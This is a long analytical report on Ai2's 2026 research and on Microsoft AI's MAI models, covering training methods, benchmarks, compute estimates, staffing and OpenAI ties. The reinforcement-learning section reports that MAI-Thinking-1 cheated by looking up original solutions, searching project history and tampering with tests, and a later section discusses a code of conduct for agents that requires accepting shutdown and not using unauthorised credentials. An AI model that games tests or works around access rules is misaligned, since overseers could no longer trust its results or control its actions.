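Dieter Fox, a University of Washington professor, heads Ai2's robotics team. According to Ai2's job advertisement for a *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, the team plans in 2027 to combine its separate tools into one open system for generating data, training robots, testing them and transferring what they learn in simulation to real machines. The transfer is difficult because a simulated object never has exactly the friction, weight and lighting of a real one, so a robot that has practised thousands of times in simulation may still drop a real test tube.

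The team also wants robots precise enough for particular research tasks, and plans to test them on real equipment with outside scientific partners. The advertisement lists laboratory automation as useful experience and mentions wet laboratories as possible partners. It also includes "model training" among the other areas where the new manager might be needed, so Ai2 expects to keep training models of some kind.

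### Climate and cancer research

In November, Google agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for climate research (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate over the next five to 50 years.

To simulate the climate over decades, Ai2 has to add the ocean to a weather model, not just run the model for longer. The ocean changes little during a ten-day forecast, but over decades it absorbs much of the extra heat and affects the whole climate. The model must also work in a warmer climate than the one in its training data. Ai2 plans to release the training code as well.

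Ai2 already had experience evaluating AI climate models. In May, *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) described a project led by Ai2 in which Nvidia, Google Research and other groups run the same climate experiment with their own AI models and compare the results.

The $6.8 million from Google would cover about 17 days of Ai2's spending at its 2024 rate, but it is more than twice the $2.75 million Ai2 estimated for training the largest Olmo 3 model. Applied work can attract money from companies that have no reason to pay for a general language model that competes with their own.

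Ai2 also expanded its work with the Paul G. Allen Research Center at Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle, marking the expansion with an event on 27 August. Ai2 (2026) described the main difficulty as building AI systems that scientists can steer during a project. For example, if new evidence makes one explanation of a tumour's behaviour less likely, researchers must be able to redirect the system towards another.

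These projects fit FFST's reported preference for practical applications. But they are weak evidence that FFST caused a change, because Ai2 also worked on climate and cancer under Farhadi, and the new climate money came from Google.

### Who else makes fully open models?

In August, Ai2 expanded its collaboration with Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where developers share open models. Ai2 had counted more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets there since spring 2024. Hugging Face also trains fully open models of its own, such as SmolLM3, but they are small.

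Several groups have released larger ones. Stanford's Marin project has trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as Olmo 3. Swiss universities developed Apertus, and a university in Abu Dhabi K2-V2. Both have 70 billion parameters and used almost six times as much computation as Olmo 3, but only K2-V2 beat it in maths.

If Ai2 never trained another large Olmo, researchers would still have large, fully open models to study, but they would lose a team that was unusually good at getting results from a small budget and documented its failed experiments as well as its successes. Lambert wrote that he had met many graduate students at one leading university who were building on Olmo. These students could move to Marin or K2-V2, but would have to repeat some of their work, since each model has its own data and training history.

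Ai2's post-training work may be a greater loss than its pretraining work. Tülu 3 gave outsiders a complete method, and models trained with it had beaten Meta's own version of Llama. Lambert complains that open methods are falling further behind, which suggests that nobody has fully replaced Ai2 in providing them.

Nvidia has by far the most money of the developers in this group. It publishes the weights and training methods of its Nemotron models, along with much of the data. Nemotron 3 Super has almost four times as many total parameters as Olmo 3. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, so it benefits when more people know how to train them. It is Ai2's strongest American competitor in open models, but also its largest corporate supporter, supplying about half of OMAI's funding.

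## April to December 2026: The models Microsoft's Superintelligence team released

Between April and November 2026, Microsoft AI released two sets of seven models, along with several smaller updates. In October it also announced MAI-Base-2, by far the largest model it had trained. The first of these models were finished or nearly finished when the Ai2 researchers arrived, but the researchers had time to contribute to the later ones.

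In April, Microsoft offered three speech and image models to developers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Two, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2, had already come out. The third, MAI-Transcribe-1, turns speech into text. Microsoft promised accurate results in 25 languages and about 50% lower chip costs, according to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained*. The hires became public in late March, too late for the new researchers to have made much difference to any of the three. Microsoft kept improving its image models, and MAI-Image-2.6 later entered the Arena ranking in second place.

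### The seven models of June

Microsoft announced seven models at its Build conference on 2 June, for reasoning, coding, transcription, speech, and creating and editing images. Five were updates of existing models, as The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* pointed out. One of the two new models was MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model with 5 billion active parameters, built into GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes it as comparable to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, but cheaper.

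The most important model was MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model. Suleyman said Microsoft AI had spent the previous six months working towards self-sufficiency and had deliberately emphasised code, mathematics, science and logic in training (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*).

Microsoft AI described the model in a long technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The "hill-climbing machine" in the report's subtitle is the company's whole system of data, training software, tests and rewards for improving one model after another. The report is unusually detailed for a company that keeps its models closed, and it allows a close comparison with Olmo 3.

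### The base model

The base model, MAI-Base-1, is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for each token. Every second layer has 512 experts, and the router picks eight of them. To save memory, the model limits attention to the last 512 tokens in five of every six layers. Olmo 3 saves memory the same way in most of its layers, but its limit is 4,096 tokens.

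Microsoft tested each design on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, because some improvements that help small models disappear in large ones. For the existing design, the researchers fitted a curve that relates the loss L, which measures prediction errors, to the training cost C:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and A and α describe how quickly the rest shrinks. If a new design reaches a certain loss, the curve shows how much compute the old design would have needed to match it. The new design's "efficiency gain" is that amount divided by the compute it used.

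Suppose A = 1, α = 0.5 and E = 1. With a budget of 4 units, the old design reaches a loss of 1.50. If the new design reaches 1.45 with the same 4 units, the old one would have needed (1/0.45)² ≈ 4.94 units to match it, so the efficiency gain is 4.94/4 ≈ 1.23.

Efficiency gain can be measured in either arithmetic operations or training time. An alternative design with experts in every layer had a gain of 1.03 when Microsoft counted operations, but only 0.82 when it counted training time, because the chips ran it less efficiently. Microsoft therefore kept experts in every second layer.

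### The training data

The main pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code. Olmo 3's pretraining mix was 7% code and 76% web pages, although Microsoft counts web pages about science and mathematics separately.

| Source | Available tokens (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
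| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Microsoft chose these proportions by training several thousand small models on different mixes and scoring each on nearly 40 private tests. Coding counted for half the score. Ai2 had used the same general method for Olmo 3, with smaller models.

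Microsoft also found a weakness in the method. In an earlier generation, it compared a mix heavy in science text with one heavy in code. Small models did better on science with the first mix. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mix led on the science test at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through training.

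The researchers traced the probable cause to two science sources of good but repetitive text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other mix. A small model may benefit from such text throughout its training, while a larger one soon learns all it can from it. Ai2 chose Olmo 3's mix using models with 30 million parameters, so it could have had the same problem without noticing. Each of Microsoft's two test runs took about 2.5 times the computation used to train the largest Olmo 3 model, so Ai2 could not have afforded the experiment.

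Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, of which 55% were code and 35% were science and mathematics. It used only text from the pretraining collection and extended the model's context to 262,144 tokens.

Unlike Ai2, Microsoft used no text written by language models in pretraining or mid-training, and tried to remove any that it had collected by accident. It also avoided distillation, in which a model learns from another developer's model. Microsoft argues that a model trained this way takes on the limits of the model it learns from and is harder to steer. Olmo 3 had relied on distillation at several stages, which was one reason it was so cheap.

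Microsoft calls its data "clean", but Willison (2026) objected that MAI-Thinking-1 has the same licensing problems as other large models, because much of its text comes from a crawl of the public web. Microsoft's crawler obeys website owners' instructions to stay away, and the company excludes known piracy sites, but neither step gives it permission from the people who wrote the remaining pages. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* notes that Microsoft has not disclosed its full list of datasets and suppliers. Outsiders have to rely on the company's description of its training data, whereas they can search Olmo 3's for a particular document.

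### Teaching the model to reason

Ai2 had first fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think on reasoning written by other companies' models. Microsoft started reinforcement learning from a model that had not been trained on such examples, so the model had to develop its own way of reasoning. This takes much longer and makes training more likely to break down.

For each problem, the model first writes 16 answers. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them are right, the software drops the problem. Otherwise the model writes a full set of 128, and the software keeps the problem only if between 10% and 80% are right. Olmo 3's training also discarded problems that the model always got right, though it used much smaller groups of answers.

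Microsoft subtracts a small penalty for long answers:

penalty = 0.25 × (share of answers that are right) × (length ÷ maximum length)

An answer of half the maximum length loses 0.1 points if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.025 if it solves it 20% of the time. The model therefore learns to answer easy problems briefly and can still think at length about hard ones. Microsoft removed the penalty in the last stage, when answers could be up to 128,000 tokens long.

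Another adjustment keeps the model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. Each update normally stops encouraging a token once its probability reaches 2.5 times its old value. If the model's choices become too predictable, the software gradually raises this limit to as much as five times, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 5%. This gives unusual approaches a better chance. When the choices become varied enough, the limit comes down again.

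When training collapsed, as it sometimes did in the early months, Microsoft collected about a million good answers from the failed run. It fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them and resumed training from that copy. It used the same technique to carry progress over to each new base model.

Microsoft trained three specialist models separately: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their answers and gave it a final round of reinforcement learning.

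For software engineering, Microsoft needed real programming problems with tests that could check the answer. It took them from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, on the website GitHub:

| Step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collect public pull requests | 102 million |
| Keep small, accepted changes that include tests and link to a described problem | 4.87 million |
| Have an AI agent build a working copy of the software | 2.08 million |
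| Check that some tests fail before the change and pass after it | 745,452 |
| Check everything again in the training system | 265,617 |

The model still cheated by looking up the original solution online, searching the project's history for it, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but acknowledged that some ways of cheating were hard to block.

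The largest reinforcement learning run used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 of them to generate answers. Ai2 had used 224 older chips for Olmo 3.

### How good was MAI-Thinking-1?

Microsoft took the scores for rival models from their developers' publications. SWE-Bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench tests how well it can work on a computer's command line. Kimi K2.6 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

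| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | 96.4 |
| GPQA | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.7 | – | – | 89.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 66.7 |

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is accurate, but Opus was far ahead on Terminal-Bench. The post also claimed state-of-the-art results for the model's size in maths, knowledge and coding, but Microsoft's own figures contradict this. Kimi K2.6 did better on every test for which both have a score, and the Kimi K2 family's base model, with 32 billion active parameters and a trillion in total, is about the same size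 as Microsoft's.

Microsoft also had professional raters compare answers to 1,276 requests. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45%. It won 43% of those with Opus 4.6 and lost 52%. The raters liked its style and brevity but found it no more accurate than Sonnet.

This was a respectable first reasoning model, especially for one trained without distillation, but it was not at the frontier in June 2026. Only selected customers could use it until August, when Microsoft released a public preview. IntuitionLabs lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens.

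### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI announced its next base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. Its 2.8 trillion total parameters are almost three times as many as MAI-Base-1's, and its 80 billion active parameters are more than twice as many. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

The same day, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. Business Insider reported the meeting, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised its report in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Suleyman said the comparison was private and relied on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

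The tests measured how well each model predicted patterns in information, not how well a finished assistant answers questions. A better base model usually leads to a better assistant, but OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-5.6, while Microsoft had only just finished pretraining.

Suleyman also told staff that the new model needed only a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model. He did not say which one, but Microsoft's public announcement compared MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

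OpenAI proposed that developers report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published scores for its own models. In November, Suleyman replied that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Faisal (2026) in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*.

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. If these are average natural logarithms per token, 0.819 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 44%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. The scores are comparable only if the models split text into tokens in the same way. MAI-Base-1 used one of OpenAI's tokenisers, so its successor may well split text as OpenAI's models do.

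"In the same ballpark" is weaker than the claim of superiority Suleyman had made to staff five weeks earlier. Both statements may be true, since they concern different tests, but only the later one comes with a public score. That score places Microsoft close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation and behind OpenAI's newest models.

### The change of scale

At six operations per active parameter for each token, the largest Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train. For MAI-Base-2, the number of chips and days allows an estimate without a token count. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 puts the top speed of a GB200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and says that training used about 20% of it. If MAI-Base-2 was equally efficient, the run took

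16,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.2 × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The last number is the seconds in a day. Dividing the result by six times the active parameters gives about 55 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | Compared with Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Each run in Microsoft's data experiment | 23 billion | 20 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
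| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 33.6 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 |
| MAI-Base-2 (estimate) | 80 billion | 55 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 24 |

If the chips ran at 15% of their top speed instead, MAI-Base-2 would have taken about 18 times as much computation as Olmo 3, or about 35 times as much if they ran at 30%. At 20% of top speed, Microsoft's cluster could have done all of Olmo 3's computation in less than two days, compared with the roughly eight weeks Ai2 needed.

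The estimate also helps to interpret Suleyman's comparisons. If OpenAI used four times as much computation, its base model took about 10²⁶ operations, which is plausible for a frontier model. But if DeepSeek had used twelve times as much, it would have needed more than 1,000 trillion tokens to train a model with 49 billion active parameters, over 30 times as many as in MAI-Base-1's main run. The "twelfth" is therefore almost certainly an efficiency gain of the kind Microsoft calculates with its ladder, based on an estimate of how much computation DeepSeek's design would need to match MAI-Base-2. It does not mean that Microsoft's training run was smaller than DeepSeek's.

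Microsoft AI predicted in its Build keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), that the computing power applied to frontier models would grow another thousandfold within a few years.

### The November models

Microsoft released seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November, and emphasised price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) makes these comparisons:

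| Model | Compared with | Quality | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Better | Less than 2% per task |

MAI Code 2 is for difficult, multi-step programming tasks, and the Flash version is for everyday coding. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that both were available on GitHub from the first day. MAI Cyber 2 Flash looks for security problems in large programs, and Microsoft compared it with GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark.

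The 5% figure is low mainly because Opus 5.5 is so expensive. If both comparisons for MAI Code 2 use the same kind of price, Opus costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and is only about 2% better on Microsoft's measure. A customer who cares about price would probably already be using GPT-6.1 Sol, and would save about 60% by switching to MAI Code 2.

A small drop in quality can also cause a proportionally larger rise in failures. If Opus solved 90% of a company's tasks, a model with 96% of its score would solve 86.4%. Failures would rise from 10 in 100 to almost 14, and somebody would have to find and fix them.

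Independent evidence is limited. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, published two days after the release, the engineer Aleinikov (2026) warns of a "cliff" in MAI Code 2's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark. This suggests that its quality relative to Opus depends heavily on the kind of work. Microsoft reported the cybersecurity result itself, and it covers only one benchmark, so it does not show that MAI Cyber 2 Flash is better than GPT-6 Astra in general.

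Microsoft built Decision-1.1, which it also announced that day, on Google's Gemma 4 rather than from scratch. The model makes quick choices within software, such as where to send a request, and does not carry the MAI name.

### Frontier tuning

Microsoft also sells "frontier tuning", which lets an organisation adapt a Microsoft model to its own data and ways of working. The data stays private, and what the model learns from it does not go into other customers' models.

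The main example is a healthcare model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its training data include genetic information and many years of patient records, according to Jungco. Such records could provide training problems with known answers. For example, if a patient came in with fatigue and joint pain in 2015 and doctors diagnosed lupus two years later, Microsoft could give the model the record up to 2015, ask it for the most likely diagnoses, and reward it for including lupus. Microsoft has not published its method, but this would be a natural extension of the reinforcement learning with checkable answers that both Microsoft and Ai2 have used.

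At Ignite, Microsoft added tools to Foundry for a similar process. A company first measures an agent's quality, safety, speed and cost. Its experts then rate and comment on what the agent did, and the company can use its own data for reinforcement learning on Microsoft's chips. If the new version does better, it becomes the baseline for the next round.

Farhadi told GeekWire in August that companies used to think of their data as their intellectual property, but "IP is also how you work". How a hospital orders tests or refers patients may be as valuable as its records. He expects competition in AI to depend more on cost, reliability and specialisation than on having the largest model. He was already interested in turning models into practical tools when he was at Ai2, but Microsoft has far more business customers to sell them to.

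Frontier tuning could also help Microsoft's smaller models compete. A small model trained well on a hospital's own cases may do better there than a larger general model, since the hospital does not need a model that excels at competition mathematics. The Mayo Clinic project will be an important test of this, but Microsoft was still working on the model when Farhadi gave the interview.

### How much can be credited to the Ai2 hires?

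Farhadi's role is the best documented. He was leading the Superintelligence team by August, so he shares responsibility for MAI-Base-2 and the November models. Microsoft said in May that the other former Ai2 researchers were working on the team's core mission and post-training. No one seems to have publicly credited any of them with a particular part of an MAI model.

The report on MAI-Thinking-1 credits only "The Microsoft AI Team", so its byline does not show which individuals worked on the model. Its table of contents has no section on contributors. Ai2's report on Olmo 3, by contrast, listed the roles of 67 people.

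Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 ten weeks after Farhadi confirmed the move. By then its base model had gone through five main generations, and the training software and much of the data must have been ready long before. The technical report lists books and journals up to March 2026 among the training data, but Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives July 2025 as the cut-off. If the later date is right, the final pretraining run cannot have started before March. It would have taken about 18 days at the speed Microsoft reports, so pretraining and the last rounds of reinforcement learning could both have happened after the first four hires arrived. They may have helped finish a model that others had designed.

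MAI-Base-2 is different because Microsoft probably asked at least one of the hires for advice on it. Pretraining took 38 days, so it must have begun by about 7 September, and possibly well before. By then the first hires had been at Microsoft for up to five and a half months, and most of the others since at least May. Soldaini and Lo were experts in training data, and Groeneveld and Walsh had experience with large pretraining runs. But their involvement is an inference from their skills and the dates, and Microsoft had described their work as post-training.

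The November models are the most likely to include work by the whole group, because they came out about eight months after the first hires and because coding and security models depend heavily on post-training.

Some of Microsoft's methods come from Ai2. To choose its mid-training data, Microsoft used "microanneals", short training runs that test one source at a time, and cited the Olmo 2 report for them. For limited attention, it cited a 2020 paper by Iz Beltagy, who now leads research on Olmo at Ai2. Microsoft also tested MAI-Thinking-1 on IFBench, a benchmark that Ai2 researchers developed. The model scored 69, almost the same as Olmo 3.1. Microsoft could have taken these methods from Ai2's publications without the hires, so their use is evidence of Ai2's influence on Microsoft but not of the hires' work there.

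Other similarities are even weaker. Many developers use small models to choose data and discard problems that are too easy or too hard. Microsoft's training software is called YOLO, like Farhadi's best-known project, but Microsoft's name stands for "You Only Launch Once". The team used the software throughout the development of MAI-Thinking-1, so the name probably has nothing to do with him.

Microsoft's most distinctive choices were nearly the opposite of Ai2's. Microsoft rejected the synthetic data and other companies' models that Ai2 used heavily. It judged its base models by how well they predicted private text, whereas Ai2 relied mainly on benchmark scores. Microsoft even excluded all material from Hugging Face, the site where Ai2 publishes its datasets. It will be easier to tell what the former Ai2 researchers changed if later MAI models use more synthetic data in pretraining, or if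 Microsoft publishes a report with individual credits.

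## August to December 2026: How the team is run and how far Microsoft still depends on OpenAI

By August 2026 Farhadi was running the Superintelligence team, according to a GeekWire profile that month. Suleyman had put himself in charge of the team at its launch, and Microsoft does not seem to have announced when the job changed hands. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI as a whole in mid-September, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Neither man's position seems to have changed by early December.

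### Farhadi's account of the team

Suleyman calls the division's goal "self-sufficiency". Farhadi's team works almost entirely on Microsoft's own frontier models, both general and specialized for a single field. He told GeekWire that AI was moving from a "frontier lab" era to a "frontier ecosystem" era. In his view, a developer must now connect a model to a customer's data and software in a way the customer trusts, as well as train a strong model. He thinks few companies have everything this requires.

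Nadella had used the same phrase in June, when he told Stratechery that he wanted many firms to have their own AI instead of relying on one developer's model. He compared this to Windows, which Microsoft kept improving while companies such as Adobe built products on it.

Farhadi favours specialised models mostly because of price. If a narrower model does a job at least as well for a fraction of the cost, he said, using it is "just a no-brainer". Nadella gave the example of an agent for the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes, where a model with 5 billion parameters got the same outcome as one with 500 billion. If both figures count active parameters, the smaller model does about 1% as much arithmetic per token as the larger one.

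As a manager, Farhadi puts personal relationships first, because people in a large organisation need to understand his reasons and trust him to deliver. He said the team had a long list of things it should do, and that he set much of it aside to concentrate on the main job.

Suleyman used the idea of AGI to explain the Superintelligence team's name, but Farhadi, who heads the team, doesn't find it useful. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he answered, "I don't understand what that means." The disagreement has had little visible effect. The team's releases so far are for work such as coding, security and transcription, where people can judge a model without defining AGI.

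Farhadi also said he was still "a big advocate of open source". He did not rule out an open model from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign of one coming soon. He argued that the industry had changed since his time at Ai2 and that there were now more credible Western open models, with businesses forming around them.

A year earlier, at Ai2, he had called fully open AI "a necessity". His newer argument works for a company that only wants to run a model, since it can choose among several developers' weights, but less well for researchers who need to see the training data. Those researchers have only a few large models to choose from, including Olmo 3, and Microsoft has hired most of the people who led the work on it. Microsoft published a long report on how it trained MAI-Thinking-1, but not the weights or data, which Ai2 would have released.

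### AI Frontiers and John Langford's criticism

Another Microsoft group, AI Frontiers, worked on new kinds of models. John Langford, a machine learning researcher, helped set it up inside Microsoft Research in 2023, after ChatGPT convinced him that a person working alone could no longer move fast enough. Its roughly 50 staff built AutoGen, which coordinates several AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Langford and others in New York looked for better ways to build and train the models themselves, but they often had too few chips.

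Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI in early September. Langford left, and on 6 November he explained why on his blog. He described the division's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research" and attributed it to the leaders who had come from Inflection AI. He did not name those leaders, but Suleyman and Simonyan both came from Inflection. He did not mention Farhadi or the other Ai2 hires.

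Langford accepted that larger models make better predictions and that the returns to scale are easier to forecast than the returns to research. He complained that the division had given up research for scale, and wrote that he could not get new ideas into use "or even seriously considered". He also decided against returning to Microsoft Research, where he thought his work would have no path into products. The other founding leaders of AI Frontiers seemed to him to have reached similar conclusions.

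Microsoft does not seem to have answered Langford directly. Before he wrote the post, it had said on a web page updated on 14 September that AI Frontiers would continue its research on agents and models inside Microsoft AI, with Ece Kamar as director, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). That was a plan, and Langford was writing about what happened over the following weeks.

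The division's June report on MAI-Thinking-1 is hard to reconcile with "aggressively not research". Microsoft AI compared model designs by how much computing they saved, found that results from small models can be misleading when choosing training data, and developed ways to keep reinforcement learning stable. But much of this work involved choosing data or choosing among designs that other developers already used. That fits a narrower version of Langford's criticism, in which the division does careful experiments but has little interest in fundamentally new methods. The report came out before his group arrived, so it cannot show how the division treated that group's ideas.

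One of those ideas was the full-bandwidth transformer, which uses recursion to get more out of a model. According to EconoTimes, Langford and his co-authors found that billion-parameter versions did as well, or nearly as well, as ordinary models trained on about 50% more tokens. If MAI-Base-2 needed about 55 trillion tokens, the same gain would save

55 − (55 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

Assuming six operations per active parameter, that is about eight times the computation Ai2 used to train the largest Olmo 3 model. The real saving would be smaller if recursion makes each token slower to process.

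The gain might also disappear at larger scale. The experiments used at most 400 billion tokens, and MAI-Base-2 has 80 times as many active parameters as the models tested. Microsoft AI tests designs on progressively larger models for this reason. Its leaders could reasonably have refused to adopt a design tested only on billion-parameter models. Refusing to test it further would be much harder to defend, given the possible saving, but Langford's account suggests that they came closer to doing that.

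Many of the Ai2 hires suit the approach he objected to, though they did not create it. He wrote that a division devoted to scaling spends most of its effort on getting, making and refining data, which is work Soldaini and Lo had led for Olmo 3.

### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened a public consultation, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) gives the draft's length as 37 pages. Suleyman described the draft to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models.

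Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must let people shut it down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program. The repair needs a password that the agent isn't allowed to use, and the agent finds it in an employee's files. Under the draft, the agent should leave the password alone and report that it could not finish, even if the repair is urgent. If an engineer tells the agent to stop halfway through, it should, even if it could finish in five more minutes.

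Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do the opposite. MAI-Thinking-1 sometimes cheated in training because the reward depended on passing the tests. To make a model follow the code, Microsoft would have to change what it rewards, for example by rewarding honest reports of failure. In September it had not yet used the draft code in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft therefore probably trained the November models without the code.

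The code applies only to MAI models. When Copilot sends a request to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the answer depends on how that company trained its model. The number of users the code affects will therefore depend on how many use Microsoft's own models.

### Which models Microsoft's products use

Nadella told Stratechery in June that every Microsoft product would have OpenAI, Anthropic and MAI models, and would let customers add their own. The mix differs from product to product:

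| Product | Models |
|---|---|
| Copilot chat | Began with OpenAI's models; by June it also had Anthropic's Opus |
| Copilot Cowork, for longer office tasks | Launched with Anthropic's models; Nadella said in June that his own version mostly used OpenAI's |
| GitHub Copilot | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's, including MAI Code 2 since November |

Cowork's documentation still listed only Anthropic's models when Nadella gave the interview, so customers may not have had the choice he described. Microsoft's own models are best established in coding, and Microsoft AI built MAI-Code-1.1-Flash into Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. There is much less evidence of MAI models doing general office work, which is what most businesses buy Copilot for.

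Microsoft has made it easier to switch between models. Several of its products use the same "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Users can choose a model or let a router choose one for each request. Microsoft could therefore move a lot of work to its own models without asking customers to change anything. It has not published the share of requests that each developer's models handle, which would be the most direct measure of how much it still needs OpenAI.

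### Do the MAI models themselves depend on OpenAI?

Microsoft AI's report says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation. But Nadella told Stratechery that "at the very end" Microsoft did use OpenAI's intellectual property. He said some of its performance gains came from a kind of distillation he called RKLD, with reinforcement learning on top.

RKLD usually means distillation with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to reduce KL(teacher ‖ student), which is large when the student is unlikely to give answers that the teacher might give. RKLD instead reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalizes the student for giving answers that the teacher would rarely give.

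Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The student is too small to copy the teacher exactly and can learn only one of two patterns:

| | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering A | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Chance of answering B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Chance of answering C | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| KL(teacher ‖ student) | – | 0.37 | 1.13 |
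| KL(student ‖ teacher) | – | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Ordinary distillation scores the first student higher, which covers both good answers but is wrong a third of the time. The reverse version scores the second higher, which nearly always gives one good answer. The reverse version is therefore attractive for a small, cheap model that has to do a particular job reliably.

Nadella did not say which models Microsoft had trained this way. He may have meant versions for particular products, or models that Microsoft adapted from OpenAI's. If he meant MAI models, some of them are better partly because of OpenAI, and Microsoft's claim to have built them independently is true only of the earlier stages of training.

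He did not present this as a problem. He said Microsoft has "effectively two frontiers", its own and OpenAI's, and wants to use whichever model is best and most efficient for each job. On this view, self-sufficiency means being able to manage without OpenAI, and Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models as long as they are worth the cost.

### The contract change of April 2026

The companies changed their October 2025 contract after six months. Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April, a month after the Ai2 hires became public.

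| Subject | October 2025 terms | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Azure, with some exceptions | Any cloud, though new products normally come to Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a total cap |
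| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

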